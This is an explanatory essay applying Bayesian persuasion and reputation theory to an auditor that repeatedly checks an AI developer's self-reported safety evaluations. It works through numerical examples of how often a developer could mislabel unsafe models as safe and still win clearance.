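# Can reputation replace binding commitment when an auditor repeatedly checks an AI developer's self-reported evaluations?

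## Self-reports, audits and what a binding commitment would change

Companies that build the most capable AI models also test them. A developer runs evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and publishes a self-report containing the results and its own judgement of the risk. Regulators, customers and independent evaluators check the parts they can and decide how far to rely on it. The developer wants them to rely on it, but usually has no way to bind itself so that it cannot publish a misleading report. However, it will release another model within months, and by then outsiders may know how accurate the last report was.

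Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes how the prospect of future dealings can discipline someone who cannot make binding promises. Under some conditions, a good reputation benefits its owner almost as much as a binding promise would. Whether this helps people who must rely on an AI developer's reports depends first on what the developer would promise if it could bind itself.

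A recent case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assessed the risks from its own systems, including the danger that AI speeds up AI research. In August Anthropic reported that AI had clearly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted by the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The company's safety policy uses that factor as a threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

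METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then checked this part of the report with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

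METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report in May, when it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Even an outside check can rest largely on what the developer supplies. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a small number of its own tests. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, so more reviews are coming.

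### One round of reporting

A simple model of this situation has two players, a developer and an auditor. The developer learns whether its new AI system meets a safety bar and reports "safe" or "unsafe". The auditor reads the report and either clears the system or refuses it. Clearing can stand for any act of reliance, such as a regulator's permission or a customer's purchase. METR doesn't issue licences, so its clearing a system would mean something like endorsing the developer's conclusion.

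Suppose that a model meets the bar for safety with probability 0.25, and that both players know this probability. I chose 0.25 to keep the arithmetic easy, and it is not an estimate of how many real models are safe. The developer gets 1 if the auditor clears the model and 0 if not, whether or not the model is safe. The auditor gets 1 for clearing a safe model or refusing an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. It therefore clears a model whenever the probability that the model is safe, given what it knows, is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 both decisions are equally good for the auditor, and the usual convention is that it does what the developer wants.) *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) analyses this same game. One of its examples is a health agency that warns the public about an infectious disease and wants people to take precautions whether or not the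 risk is high.

Game theorists predict what happens by looking for an equilibrium, a plan for each player such that neither could do better by changing only its own plan. In a single round with no commitment, the developer's report is what economists call cheap talk. Sending it doesn't reduce the developer's payoff, it binds nobody, and the auditor cannot verify it before deciding. If the auditor believed "safe" reports, the developer would call every model safe. The reports would then carry no information, so the auditor would be left with its starting belief of 0.25, which is too low to clear any model.

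No other code avoids this problem. Whatever the developer knows, it prefers the message most likely to win clearance, so every message it uses must be equally likely to win clearance. If that probability were above zero, the auditor would have to believe after every message that the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. But the auditor's beliefs must average 25%, so they cannot all be 50% or more. The auditor therefore refuses every model, and the developer earns 0. The auditor is still right 75% of the time, because three models in four are unsafe.

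If reports were always true, the auditor would clear exactly the safe models. The developer would earn 0.25 and the auditor would always be right, so both would be better off than under cheap talk. But truthful reporting is not an equilibrium of the single round, because a developer with an unsafe model gets 0 for admitting it and would get 1 for lying to a trusting auditor.

### The promise a developer would most like to make

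A binding commitment is a reporting rule that the developer fixes in advance, announces to the auditor and cannot break. Committing to full honesty would raise the developer's payoff from 0 to 0.25, but a different rule would raise it further. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out the best rule for problems of this kind. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the investigation's outcome truthfully, but can design the investigation to get convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

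In the AI example, let the developer call every safe model safe, and call an unsafe model safe with probability x. When the auditor hears "safe", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the report is true:

P(safe, given a "safe" report) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75x)

The auditor clears the model if this is at least 0.5, which holds when x is at most 1/3. The developer wants x as high as possible, so it picks 1/3. Out of 100 models, it reports all 25 safe ones and 25 of the 75 unsafe ones as safe. The auditor clears all 50, and the developer earns 0.50.

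The auditor can never clear more than 50 models in 100, because only 25 are safe and every cleared model has to look at least 50% likely to be safe. The 0.50 is the developer's commitment payoff, the most it could earn if it could bind itself to a reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender with full commitment does at least as well as it could in any other communication game.

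| Situation | Developer's payoff | Auditor is right | Mistakes per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor ignores reports | 0 | 75% | 25 safe models refused |
| Reports are always true | 0.25 | 100% | None |
| Developer binds itself to its favourite rule | 0.50 | 75% | 25 unsafe models cleared |

Under the developer's favourite rule, the auditor makes as many mistakes as it would if it ignored the reports, but it clears 25 unsafe models instead of holding back 25 safe ones. This difference appears in the last column but not in the accuracy figures. The example assumes that the auditor considers the two mistakes equally bad. A real auditor might consider clearing an unsafe model worse, and would then demand stronger evidence before clearing any model.

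The auditor discounts a "safe" report, believing that the model is only 50% likely to be safe, but it clears the model anyway. Its reliance rate, the probability that it acts on a "safe" report, is 100%, even though it gains nothing from the reports. A high reliance rate is therefore poor evidence that a developer is honest.

A developer could follow a rule that mislabels one unsafe model in three without randomizing its reports or lying. It could fix in advance a test that every safe model passes and that one unsafe model in three also passes, then publish each result accurately. The error rate would be the same as with random mislabeling. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor works this way, by choosing what to investigate. A promise to publish every test result accurately therefore falls well short of a promise that every model labeled "safe" is safe.

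### How much commitment is enough

Kamenica and Gentzkow list cases where something close to binding commitment exists. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers who want a leading medical journal to consider a clinical trial must register it before they enrol the first patient. Kamenica and Gentzkow also include organisations that commit to procedures "informally through reputation", but only in passing and without modelling it.

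Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm reading the report cannot tell which has happened. The same applies to a developer whose safety team reports honestly but whose management sometimes steps in and declares the model safe.

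If management steps in 20% of the time, a "safe" report is true with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or about 0.63, so the auditor clears the model and the developer earns 0.40. If management steps in one time in three, its interference and the team's honesty together reproduce the developer's favourite rule, and the developer earns the full 0.50. At 40%, the probability drops to about 0.45, the auditor refuses everything and the developer earns 0. No other official rule would help, because the interference alone causes too many unsafe models to be reported as safe. In this example, a commitment that holds two times in three is worth as much to the developer as a perfect one, but a commitment that holds 60% of the time is worth nothing.

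### Repetition, types and reputation

So far the players have met only once. In a repeated game they play the same round many times, and what happened earlier can affect what they do later. The developer is long-lived and cares about all the rounds. Theorists usually treat the auditor as short-lived, so each round's auditor looks at the record and tries to get the current decision right. The developer's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. Monitoring is what later auditors learn about whether past reports were true. In the simplest case, they learn soon after each round whether that round's report was true.

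Repetition can make honesty an equilibrium without any commitment. Suppose auditors trust the developer until they catch it falsely reporting a model as safe, then ignore its reports permanently. A developer with an unsafe model that lies gets 1 today and 0 in every later round. If it admits the truth, it gets 0 today and an average of 0.25 in every later round. Those later rounds are worth 0.25 × δ / (1 − δ) today, where δ is how much the developer values the next release relative to this one. Honesty is at least as good as lying if that value is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.8.

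This is only one of many equilibria, so repetition makes good behaviour possible but is not enough to predict it. If every auditor ignores every report, the developer has no reason to tell the truth, and the auditors are therefore right to ignore the reports. That is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience.

People often call the trust in the first of these equilibria a reputation. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) distinguishes this loose use of the word from a stricter one, which applies when auditors are unsure what type of developer they face. A strategic type reports whatever serves its long-run payoff. A commitment type always follows a fixed reporting rule, perhaps because of its founders' convictions or an internal procedure that nobody can override. Reputation in the strict sense is the probability that the auditor assigns to facing the commitment type. It rises and falls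 with the developer's record, and a strategic developer can raise it by behaving as the commitment type would.

The commitment type may be honest, or it may follow a rule that allows some false "safe" reports, such as the one-in-three rule. An honest type never issues a false "safe", so a single one brings the developer's reputation to zero. Under the one-in-three rule, a single false "safe" doesn't show that the developer has broken the rule, so auditors have to count them over many releases to see whether they occur more often than the rule allows.

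### Two things that "replacing commitment" can mean

Mathevet and colleagues ask whether reputation can replace legal commitment, and answer that it can "in value terms" if the institution is very patient and the set of possible types is rich enough. Value here means the sender's payoff, so in the AI example, reputation replaces commitment if it brings the developer's payoff close to 0.50. A regulator or a member of the public who asks the same question probably wants to know whether reputation can replace a rule of full honesty, under which the developer earns 0.25 and the auditor is always right. Reputation can't succeed in both senses, because when the developer earns 0.50, the auditor clears 25 unsafe models in every 100.

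The gap between the two meanings depends on how cautious the auditor is. Suppose the auditor minds clearing an unsafe model nine times as much as refusing a safe one. It then clears a model only if the model is at least 90% likely to be safe, and the best the developer can do is 0.25 / 0.9, or about 0.28. The developer's preferred rule mislabels about one unsafe model in 27, so fewer than three of every 100 models, safe and unsafe together, are unsafe ones that get cleared. With a strict enough auditor, the promise the developer would most like to make is almost a promise to be honest.

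With the original even-odds auditor, the gap is wide, and ordinary repetition cannot close it. If a developer that everyone knows to be strategic sometimes lies about unsafe models and sometimes admits the truth, it must do equally well either way, or it would always choose the better option. It could therefore tell the truth every time and lose nothing, and truth-telling earns at most 0.25 a round. So patience alone can support full honesty, as one equilibrium among several, but never the 0.50. Doubt about the developer's type removes that limit. According to theorems that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1989 and 1992, a patient enough developer can count on nearly 0.50 if auditors give some probability, however small, to a type whose rule is close to the developer's favourite.

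## Fudenberg and Levine's bound on what a reputation is worth

These theorems grew out of a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store with a branch in each of many towns and one possible rival in each. Town by town, the rival decides whether to enter the market. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain why a chain that everyone knows to be rational cannot frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, even though this seems the obvious strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain would share the market, and the rival enters because it expects this. Fighting in the second-last town would therefore not deter the last rival, so the chain would share in that town too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town.

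Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attribute the paradox to the rivals' certainty. If rivals are sure what the chain wants, its past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior", and a rival that has watched a hundred price wars still expects to enter without one. Similarly, an auditor who is certain that a developer is strategic need not believe its next report, however many honest reports came before it.

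Both papers therefore add a little doubt. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A rival gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if it fights. Rivals then stay out of every town except possibly the last three, however many towns there are. Even a chain that dislikes price wars would fight an early entrant, because sharing the market once would reveal this dislike to every later rival. Rivals know this, so nobody enters the early towns and the chain never has to fight there.

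The economists found the equilibrium by working backwards from the last town, so their results required a last town. They also had to specify which unusual types of chain the rivals considered possible. This second requirement looked like a serious problem, as Wolitzky (2024) describes in *Lecture 9*. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin had shown that, in games where all the players are long-lived, a theorist can obtain almost any outcome better than the one-round equilibrium by choosing the unlikely type to suit. Nobody has a list of all the types of AI developer that might exist, so a prediction that changes with the list would be of little use to an auditor.

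Fudenberg and Levine got around this by looking for the least the long-lived player could earn in any equilibrium, without working out the equilibrium itself.

### The two theorems

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents give some positive probability to a type that always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to, then the long-lived player's payoff in every equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the commitment payoff as the player's discount factor approaches 1.

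The 1989 theorem applies when opponents see past actions perfectly and the commitment is pure, meaning that it involves no randomizing, as in "always report the truth." *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the result to noisy observation. The same mathematics covers mixed commitments, such as "call one unsafe model in three safe, at random," because an auditor learns little about a random rule from a single report, just as it learns little about a fixed rule from a single noisy audit.

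Mailath gives one formula for both cases. Let v be what the developer earns per round by following the commitment type's rule when auditors respond as they would to that rule. (If two responses are equally good for the auditor, v counts the one that is worse for the developer.) Let m be the worst payoff the developer can get in a round. Then for any small positive number η there is a whole number K such that, in every equilibrium:

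developer's average payoff ≥ (1 − η) × δ^K × v + (1 − (1 − η) × δ^K) × m

The average gives more weight to earlier rounds, by an amount that depends on the developer's patience δ. If the developer behaves like the commitment type, K is the maximum number of rounds in which auditors fail to respond as they would to that type. With probability η, an unlucky run of evidence pushes the number above K. The term δ^K is the share of the weight that falls after the first K rounds. In the AI example, m is 0 because the developer's worst outcome is a refusal, so the floor is (1 − η) × δ^K × v.

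K depends on the payoffs, on η, on how much auditors learn from each round, and on the probability they initially assign to the commitment type. It doesn't depend on δ or on which equilibrium the players are in. Because K stays fixed, δ^K approaches 1 as δ does, which is why patience matters so much in the theorem.

### Why auditors have to be able to tell rules apart

The formula assumes statistical identification, meaning that no two reporting rules produce the same pattern of evidence. Later auditors can infer the rule from a long record if they learn both what the developer reported and whether the model was safe, but not from the reports alone.

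To see why, suppose that auditors initially give a probability of 5% to the developer being always honest. An honest developer calls a quarter of its models safe. A strategic developer could call a random quarter of its models safe, and auditors who never learned the truth could not tell the two apart, so the probability would stay at 5%. A "safe" report would then be true with probability 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.29, and auditors would refuse every model. This is an equilibrium in which the developer earns 0, however patient it is. Switching to honest reports wouldn't help, because auditors couldn't detect the change.

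A weaker bound still holds when identification fails. Wolitzky's version of the theorem assumes that auditors may respond as if the developer were following any rule that would produce almost the same evidence, including the worst one for the developer. Here that rule is random labelling, so the bound is 0.

Sometimes the opponents' choices prevent them from learning how a player would behave. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a customer who first decides whether to buy from a firm, which then decides how hard to work. Later customers learn about the firm's effort only if somebody buys. A firm with no customers cannot show that it would work hard, so it can be stuck with a payoff of 0 even though customers think it might be the hard-working type. The 1989 paper already contained a warning about such games. An AI developer could be stuck in the same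 way if the truth about a model came out only after an auditor had cleared it.

### Counting the surprises

The 1989 theorem has a short proof, and the running example shows all of its steps. Auditors again start by giving 5% to a type that always tells the truth, but now everyone learns after each round whether the model was safe. Suppose also that every type reports safe models as safe, so developers differ only in what they say about unsafe ones. (Without this assumption, an accurate "safe" report could surprise auditors too. The numbers would change, but the argument would still work.)

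The proof has a strategic developer copy the honest type in every round and counts how often auditors can distrust it, meaning that they would refuse a model it called safe.

An auditor relies on a "safe" report only if it expects the developer to mislabel at most one unsafe model in three. If it distrusts the developer, it must therefore expect the developer to admit that an unsafe model is unsafe less than two-thirds of the time. This expectation averages over all the types the auditor considers possible. The honest type always admits the truth, so the auditor must think that the other types often lie.

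Now the developer has an unsafe model and admits it. By Bayes' rule:

new reputation = old reputation / (probability that the auditor gave to an admission)

The auditor gave the admission a probability below 2/3, so the developer's reputation grows by a factor of more than 1.5. If each admission were only just surprising enough to be compatible with distrust, the reputation would climb like this:

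| Admissions under distrust | Reputation is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 7 | 85% |

An eighth step would take the reputation, which is a probability, above 100%, so the developer can make at most 7 admissions while auditors distrust it. (Once the reputation passes two-thirds, the honest type alone makes admissions likely enough for the auditor to trust the developer.) If auditors start at 1% instead of 5%, the maximum is 11.

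The 7 admissions need not come in a row, because the limit applies to the total over the whole game. Auditors might trust the developer for years, become suspicious when they expect a strategic developer to start lying, and trust it again after a few more admissions. The limit also holds whatever the auditors think a strategic developer would do and whatever other strange types they consider possible, so the theorem avoids the earlier work's dependence on such details.

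Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general argument. After any number of rounds in which the developer has copied the commitment type, its reputation equals the starting probability divided by the product of the probabilities auditors gave to each of its actions. Each action auditors thought unlikely makes the product smaller and the reputation larger. Since the reputation can't exceed 1, the number of such actions is limited. If "unlikely" means a probability below q, the limit is the logarithm of the starting probability divided by the logarithm of q. In the example, log 0.05 / log (2/3) is about 7.4, so the limit is 7 admissions.

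Rounds with safe models don't change the reputation, because every type reports them the same way. Since 75% of models are unsafe, 7 admissions take about 9 rounds on average. The developer loses nothing by admitting the truth in these rounds, because the auditor would have refused the model anyway. The chain store had to fight price wars to build its reputation, while a distrusted AI developer only has to wait. Later, when a lie would win clearance, being honest means giving up that clearance.

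The last step turns this count into a bound on the developer's payoff. A strategic developer could copy the honest type. No player in an equilibrium can gain by changing its own plan, so in every equilibrium the developer must earn at least as much as it would by copying.

The argument doesn't need a full equilibrium. According to Wolitzky, auditors only have to respond sensibly to some strategy they think a strategic developer might follow, and the developer has to respond sensibly to them. The auditors' theory of the developer could be wrong. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 1* that the results also hold for games with a long but finite number of rounds.

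### How much patience it takes

Suppose there are 10 rounds of distrust, a little more than the average of 9. They lower the developer's payoff most if they all come at the start, when rounds carry the most weight. The developer then earns nothing for 10 rounds and an average of 0.25 in each later one, so its floor is δ^10 × 0.25.

With δ = 0.9, only 35% of the total weight falls after the tenth round, and the floor is about 0.09. If δ rises to 0.98 and the auditors are just as suspicious, that share is 82% and the floor is about 0.20. A developer that released a model every four months would need more than three years to get through 10 rounds, so a company that might run out of money before then has little reason to value what comes afterwards.

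The term η allows for bad luck, because several safe models sometimes come in a row, leaving the developer nothing to admit. The chance that 12 rounds contain fewer than 7 unsafe models is about 5%. Setting K to 12 and η to 0.05 in Mailath's formula gives a floor of about 0.19 at δ = 0.98. This is slightly lower than the figure of 0.20 because the formula counts the developer's payoff as zero in the unlucky cases.

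Patience can make up for a very low starting reputation. Wolitzky points out that the developer's shortfall is proportional to 1 − δ and grows only logarithmically as the starting probability falls. If auditors thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the developer was the honest type, the limit would rise from 7 admissions to 34, or about 45 rounds. The floor would be 0.10 at δ = 0.98 and 0.24 at δ = 0.999. But if the starting probability is zero, no number of admissions can raise it, and the theorem guarantees the developer nothing.

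### A reputation for honesty and a reputation for something less

If auditors think the developer might be a type that always reports honestly, the developer is guaranteed a payoff of only about 0.25, however patient it is. This is what it would earn from honest reports that auditors believe. For the guarantee to be near 0.50, auditors must think the developer might be a type that lies about unsafe models at nearly the ideal rate of one in three.

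The rate of mislabeling unsafe models has to be slightly below one in three, because at exactly one in three the auditor is indifferent between clearing and refusing. The theorem has to allow for refusal, so the guarantee can come arbitrarily close to 0.50 but not reach it. If a type mislabels 30% of unsafe models, auditors strictly prefer to clear, and a developer that copies that type earns 0.475 per round once auditors expect that rule.

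Such a reputation takes much longer to establish. A single admission looks like strong evidence when the auditor is distinguishing a developer that never lies from one that lies at least a third of the time. Distinguishing a developer that lies 30% of the time from one that lies 34% of the time takes a great many reports. Mailath and Samuelson show the same effect with a firm whose customers want good service more than half the time. By their measure of the evidence in each round, customers may need about 12 times as many rounds to recognize a firm that works hard two-thirds of the time as one that always does.

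The same method, due to the economist Olivier Gossner, gives the figures below for the AI example. In each row, auditors start by assigning 5% probability to that row's type. The third column is an upper limit on the average number of rounds of distrust if the developer copies that type, and the last two columns are the resulting floors.

| Unsafe models the type calls safe | Payoff per round once auditors expect this rule | Rounds of distrust, at most | Floor at δ = 0.98 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
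|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 27 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 91 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.475 | 1,570 | Almost 0 | 0.10 |

At three releases a year, 1,570 rounds would take more than 500 years. Rounds would pass faster if each evaluation result counted separately, provided that auditors later learned whether each one was true. So the promise of nearly 0.50 holds in the limit, but it is worth very little to a developer with realistic patience. At δ = 0.98, the honest type gives the highest floor of the four, even though a reputation for occasional lying would be worth more once the developer had it.

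This is better for auditors than the limit suggests, but it is weak evidence about what will happen, because the table shows the least a developer is guaranteed to earn, and it may earn more. The figures also depend on the even-odds auditor. The developer would have much less to gain by lying to the cautious auditor from the previous section.

The 1992 paper also gives an upper limit on what a patient developer can earn. If the evidence identifies the reporting rule, then for almost all payoffs this limit approaches the commitment payoff too. Auditors learn from the record, so in all but a limited number of rounds they respond correctly to how a strategic developer really behaves. In the AI example, a developer that can't bind itself may do nearly as well as one that can, but in the long run it can't do noticeably better. When auditors consider a wide enough range of types possible, the lower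 and upper limits meet at 0.50.

### What the bound leaves open

The proof uses honest reporting only to calculate what a patient developer could get. The developer is free to do something else that pays at least as well, so the proof doesn't establish that it will report honestly to build a reputation. Pei lists reading the theorem that way among the common misunderstandings, and notes that a strategic player may even prefer to reveal itself in the first round.

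Auditors also don't have to become convinced that the developer is the honest type. Suppose a strategic developer is patient enough to tell the truth in every round because it fears losing the auditors' trust. Both types then behave identically, so auditors can't learn from an admission which type they face. The developer's reputation stays at 5%, yet auditors correctly believe every report. As Wolitzky puts it, repeating the commitment action convinces the opponents only that the player will take it again, which is all the payoff bound requires.

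Pei adds that the theorem implies little about how well the short-lived players do, since it doesn't settle how the long-lived player behaves. This may be the most important gap for AI, because a bound on the developer's payoff can't reassure a regulator that cares about unsafe models getting through. A payoff of at least 0.20 is consistent with a developer that tells the truth or one that misleads auditors fairly often. Even if a developer always followed the 30% rule, and so earned 0.475, the auditor would be right only 77.5% of the time, compared with 75% if it ignored the reports.

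### The assumptions behind the proof

Five assumptions do most of the work, and each might fail for a real AI developer:

- Auditors give the commitment type a positive probability from the start. Bayes' rule can multiply a small number into a large one, but it can't do anything with zero.
- The developer's type never changes. Admissions from five years ago count in full because the same type made them. If new managers can turn an honest company into a strategic one, old evidence is worth less.
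- Each auditor is short-lived and cares only about the current model. A long-lived auditor might suspect that the developer will stay honest only until somebody relies on it, and then punish the auditor for doing so. Wolitzky explains that no amount of good behaviour under distrust can rule this out, because the auditor has never seen what happens after it starts to trust.
- Everyone learns the truth after each round. If auditors find out late, or only about some models, they need more rounds to reach the same level of confidence. If they never find out, the developer may be no better off than it was without a reputation.
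- The game stays the same. In the example, every model has the same 25% chance of being safe, and every clearance is worth 1 to the developer. If one future model were worth more than all the others together, the developer could be honest about small things for years and still lie about that one.

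## Whether the auditor comes to discount reports

An auditor can discount a "safe" report in its beliefs or in its actions. Discounted belief means not fully believing the report, for example by thinking that the model is 60% likely to be safe. Partial reliance means acting on such reports only some of the time, for example by clearing two out of every three models that the developer calls safe. One can occur without the other. Under the developer's favourite rule, the auditor only half believes a "safe" report but always acts on it.

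Fudenberg and Levine's theorems leave the players' behaviour open, so they can't settle whether the auditor discounts its belief in reports or relies on them only partly. Mathevet and colleagues work out that behaviour in a paper that Mathevet (2026) now lists as *Reputation and Information Design*. Their model predicts discounted belief, which follows from Bayes' rule whenever the auditor thinks the developer might lie. It mostly doesn't predict partial reliance. If the developer is fairly patient and the auditor can only clear or refuse, the auditor acts on every "safe" report in the equilibria that are best for the developer, except perhaps for a while after it catches a lie by a developer with a poor reputation.

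### How much of a report the auditor believes

Suppose that the commitment type calls every safe model safe, and also calls a random 20% of unsafe models safe.

In the developer's best equilibria, the strategic type also reports every safe model truthfully. Calling a safe model unsafe would lose a clearance and reveal that the developer was not the commitment type. The two types therefore differ only in how often they lie about unsafe models. Let β be the developer's reputation and s the strategic type's rate of lying about unsafe models. Then:

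expected lying rate = 0.2 × β + s × (1 − β)

P(safe, given a "safe" report) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × expected lying rate)

Mathevet and colleagues show that as the developer becomes very patient, its lying rate s approaches one in three, the rate it would choose if it could bind itself. This holds at every reputation except those very close to 0 or 1, even though the only type the developer can imitate here lies less often.

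At a reputation of 0.5, the expected lying rate is therefore about 27%, and the auditor puts the probability that a "safe" report is true at 56%, up from 25% before the report. A better reputation raises this probability only a little. At a reputation of 0.9 it is 61%, and even an auditor that was certain it faced the commitment type would put it at only 62.5%, because that type lies too.

All these figures are above 0.5, so the auditor still clears every model that the developer calls safe, even though it correctly doubts the reports. At a reputation of 0.5, it expects to clear 45 of every 100 models, including 20 unsafe ones.

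The auditor discounts reports because it expects some lies, and it need not be suspicious by temperament to do so. There would be no discount if it expected no lies, as in the equilibrium where a patient developer always tells the truth.

### How the record changes the reputation

As before, the reputation changes only when a model turns out to be unsafe. Bayes' rule then gives:

reputation after a false "safe" = 0.2β / (0.2β + s(1 − β))

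reputation after an admission = 0.8β / (0.8β + (1 − s)(1 − β))

When s is one in three, a false "safe" lowers a developer's reputation from 50% to 37.5%, while an admission raises it from 50% to 54.5%. A false "safe" multiplies the odds (the probability of the commitment type divided by the probability of the strategic type) by 0.6, and an admission multiplies them by 1.2, so about 2.8 admissions offset one false "safe".

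Auditors don't expect a developer's reputation to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed their beliefs. But a strategic developer lies more often than auditors expect, since they allow for the possibility that it is the commitment type, so its reputation tends to fall. If it lies about one unsafe model in three, its reputation takes about 80 rounds on average to fall from 50% to 5%, or 27 years at three releases a year. Mathevet and colleagues point out that a 2004 theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson applies to their game, so the strategic developer's reputation eventually disappears.

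### Low, middling and high reputations

The game has many equilibria, so Mathevet and colleagues look for the best and worst ones for the developer at each reputation. Their computer program starts with every payoff that could conceivably occur and repeatedly removes those that no equilibrium could support. They ran it for many combinations of patience, the share of models that are safe, and the commitment type's lying rate. In the developer's best equilibria, behaviour falls into three regions:

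| Reputation | What the strategic type does with an unsafe model | What the auditor does with a "safe" report | What a lie costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Region 1) | Lies just often enough to leave the auditor at 50% | Clears the model, with rare exceptions | Some reputation, plus a further punishment |
| Middling (Region 2) | Lies less than the auditor would tolerate | Always clears the model | Some reputation |
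| High (Region 3) | Always lies | Always clears the model | Some reputation, but too little to deter it |

The boundaries depend on how much the developer gains by lying. A clearance today adds 1 − δ to the developer's average payoff. For the developer to be indifferent between lying and admitting the truth, its average payoff from the next round on must be higher after an admission than after a lie by (1 − δ) / δ. At δ = 0.98, this difference is about 0.02.

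In the middle region, the change in reputation produces exactly this gap. If the strategic type lied more often, an admission would be stronger evidence of the commitment type and a lie would be stronger evidence against it, so the strategic type would do better by admitting the truth. If it lied less often, it would do better by lying. It therefore lies at the rate that makes lying and admitting the truth equally good for it.

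This is how doubt about the developer's type removes the 0.25 limit on ordinary repetition. The developer could still do equally well by always telling the truth, but each admission now raises its reputation, until eventually it can lie and still win clearance. Mathevet and colleagues compare reputation to an inventory that the developer builds up by admitting the truth and runs down by lying.

In the high region, the strategic developer lies every time. Once its reputation is above about 83%, auditors would clear a "safe" model even if they knew that the strategic type always lied, because the average lying rate would still be below one in three. But the developer starts lying every time only at a much higher reputation. If the strategic type never admitted the truth, auditors would take a single admission as proof that a developer was the commitment type, so a strategic developer that made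 one could get every later model cleared. It gives up this opportunity only if it would be almost as well off after a lie. At δ = 0.98, its average payoff after the lie would have to be at least 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The high region therefore covers only reputations extremely close to certainty, and it shrinks to nothing as patience grows.

In the low region, losing reputation is not enough of a deterrent. A higher lying rate would make each report more revealing and widen the gap, but auditors would then refuse every model. The strategic type therefore lies at the highest rate auditors will tolerate:

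s = (1/3 − 0.2β) / (1 − β)

The strategic type lies with probability 34% at a reputation of 5% and 37% at a reputation of 20%, if both reputations are in the low region. It lies more as its reputation improves because auditors more readily believe they face the commitment type. To deter more lying than this, the players switch after a lie to an equilibrium that is worse for the developer than its new reputation alone would require.

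Mathevet and colleagues prove these descriptions on the assumption that the developer's best payoff always rises with its reputation. They don't prove the assumption, but it held for every combination they computed. The claim that s approaches one in three also needs the lying rate to rise with reputation when the developer is very patient. The computations turned up exceptions to this at some levels of patience, although the researchers had expected none and had tried to prove there were none. At high patience it failed for only one combination, in which 45% of models were safe.

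### What the developer earns

The formula for the developer's long-run value relies on the fact that lying and admitting the truth give the developer the same payoff in the middle region, so any pattern of the two yields the same value there. Mathevet and colleagues pick the pattern that is easiest to evaluate, in which the developer admits the truth when its reputation is below some level and lies otherwise. This keeps its reputation roughly constant.

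With 2.8 admissions for every lie, the developer lies about one unsafe model in 3.8, or 26%. It also wins clearance for every safe model. If b is the commitment type's lying rate, the general formula is:

value = 0.25 + 0.75 × log[(1 − b) / (1 − s)] / log[s(1 − b) / ((1 − s)b)]

With b = 0.2 and s = 1/3, the fraction is log 1.2 / log 2, or 0.263, and the value is about 0.447. This value is the limit for a very patient developer in its best equilibrium. At δ = 0.98, a related formula gives about 0.455 at the reputation where the middle region begins, with an error of up to 0.06.

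The developer's value of 0.447 lies between the nearly 0.40 that a patient developer could get by copying the commitment type and the 0.50 it would get if it could commit. It gets more than it would by copying because it can lie about 26% of unsafe models without losing reputation, while the commitment type lies about only 20%. It gets less than 0.50 because reaching that payoff would require lying about one in three unsafe models, which would gradually use up its reputation.

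The same formula gives these values for other types:

| Unsafe models the type calls safe | Payoff if auditors were certain of the type | Long-run value for a very patient strategic developer | Admissions needed to make up for one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.447 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.475 | 0.487 | 2.2 |

### The danger of imitating the ideal liar

A developer with any fixed level of patience does badly by imitating a type whose lying rate is too close to one in three, although the table seems to suggest getting as close as possible. Mathevet and colleagues prove, again assuming that payoffs rise with reputation, that if the type's lying rate is close enough to one in three, then unless the developer's reputation is almost perfect, its best payoff is barely above 0.25, about what it would get with no reputation to build.

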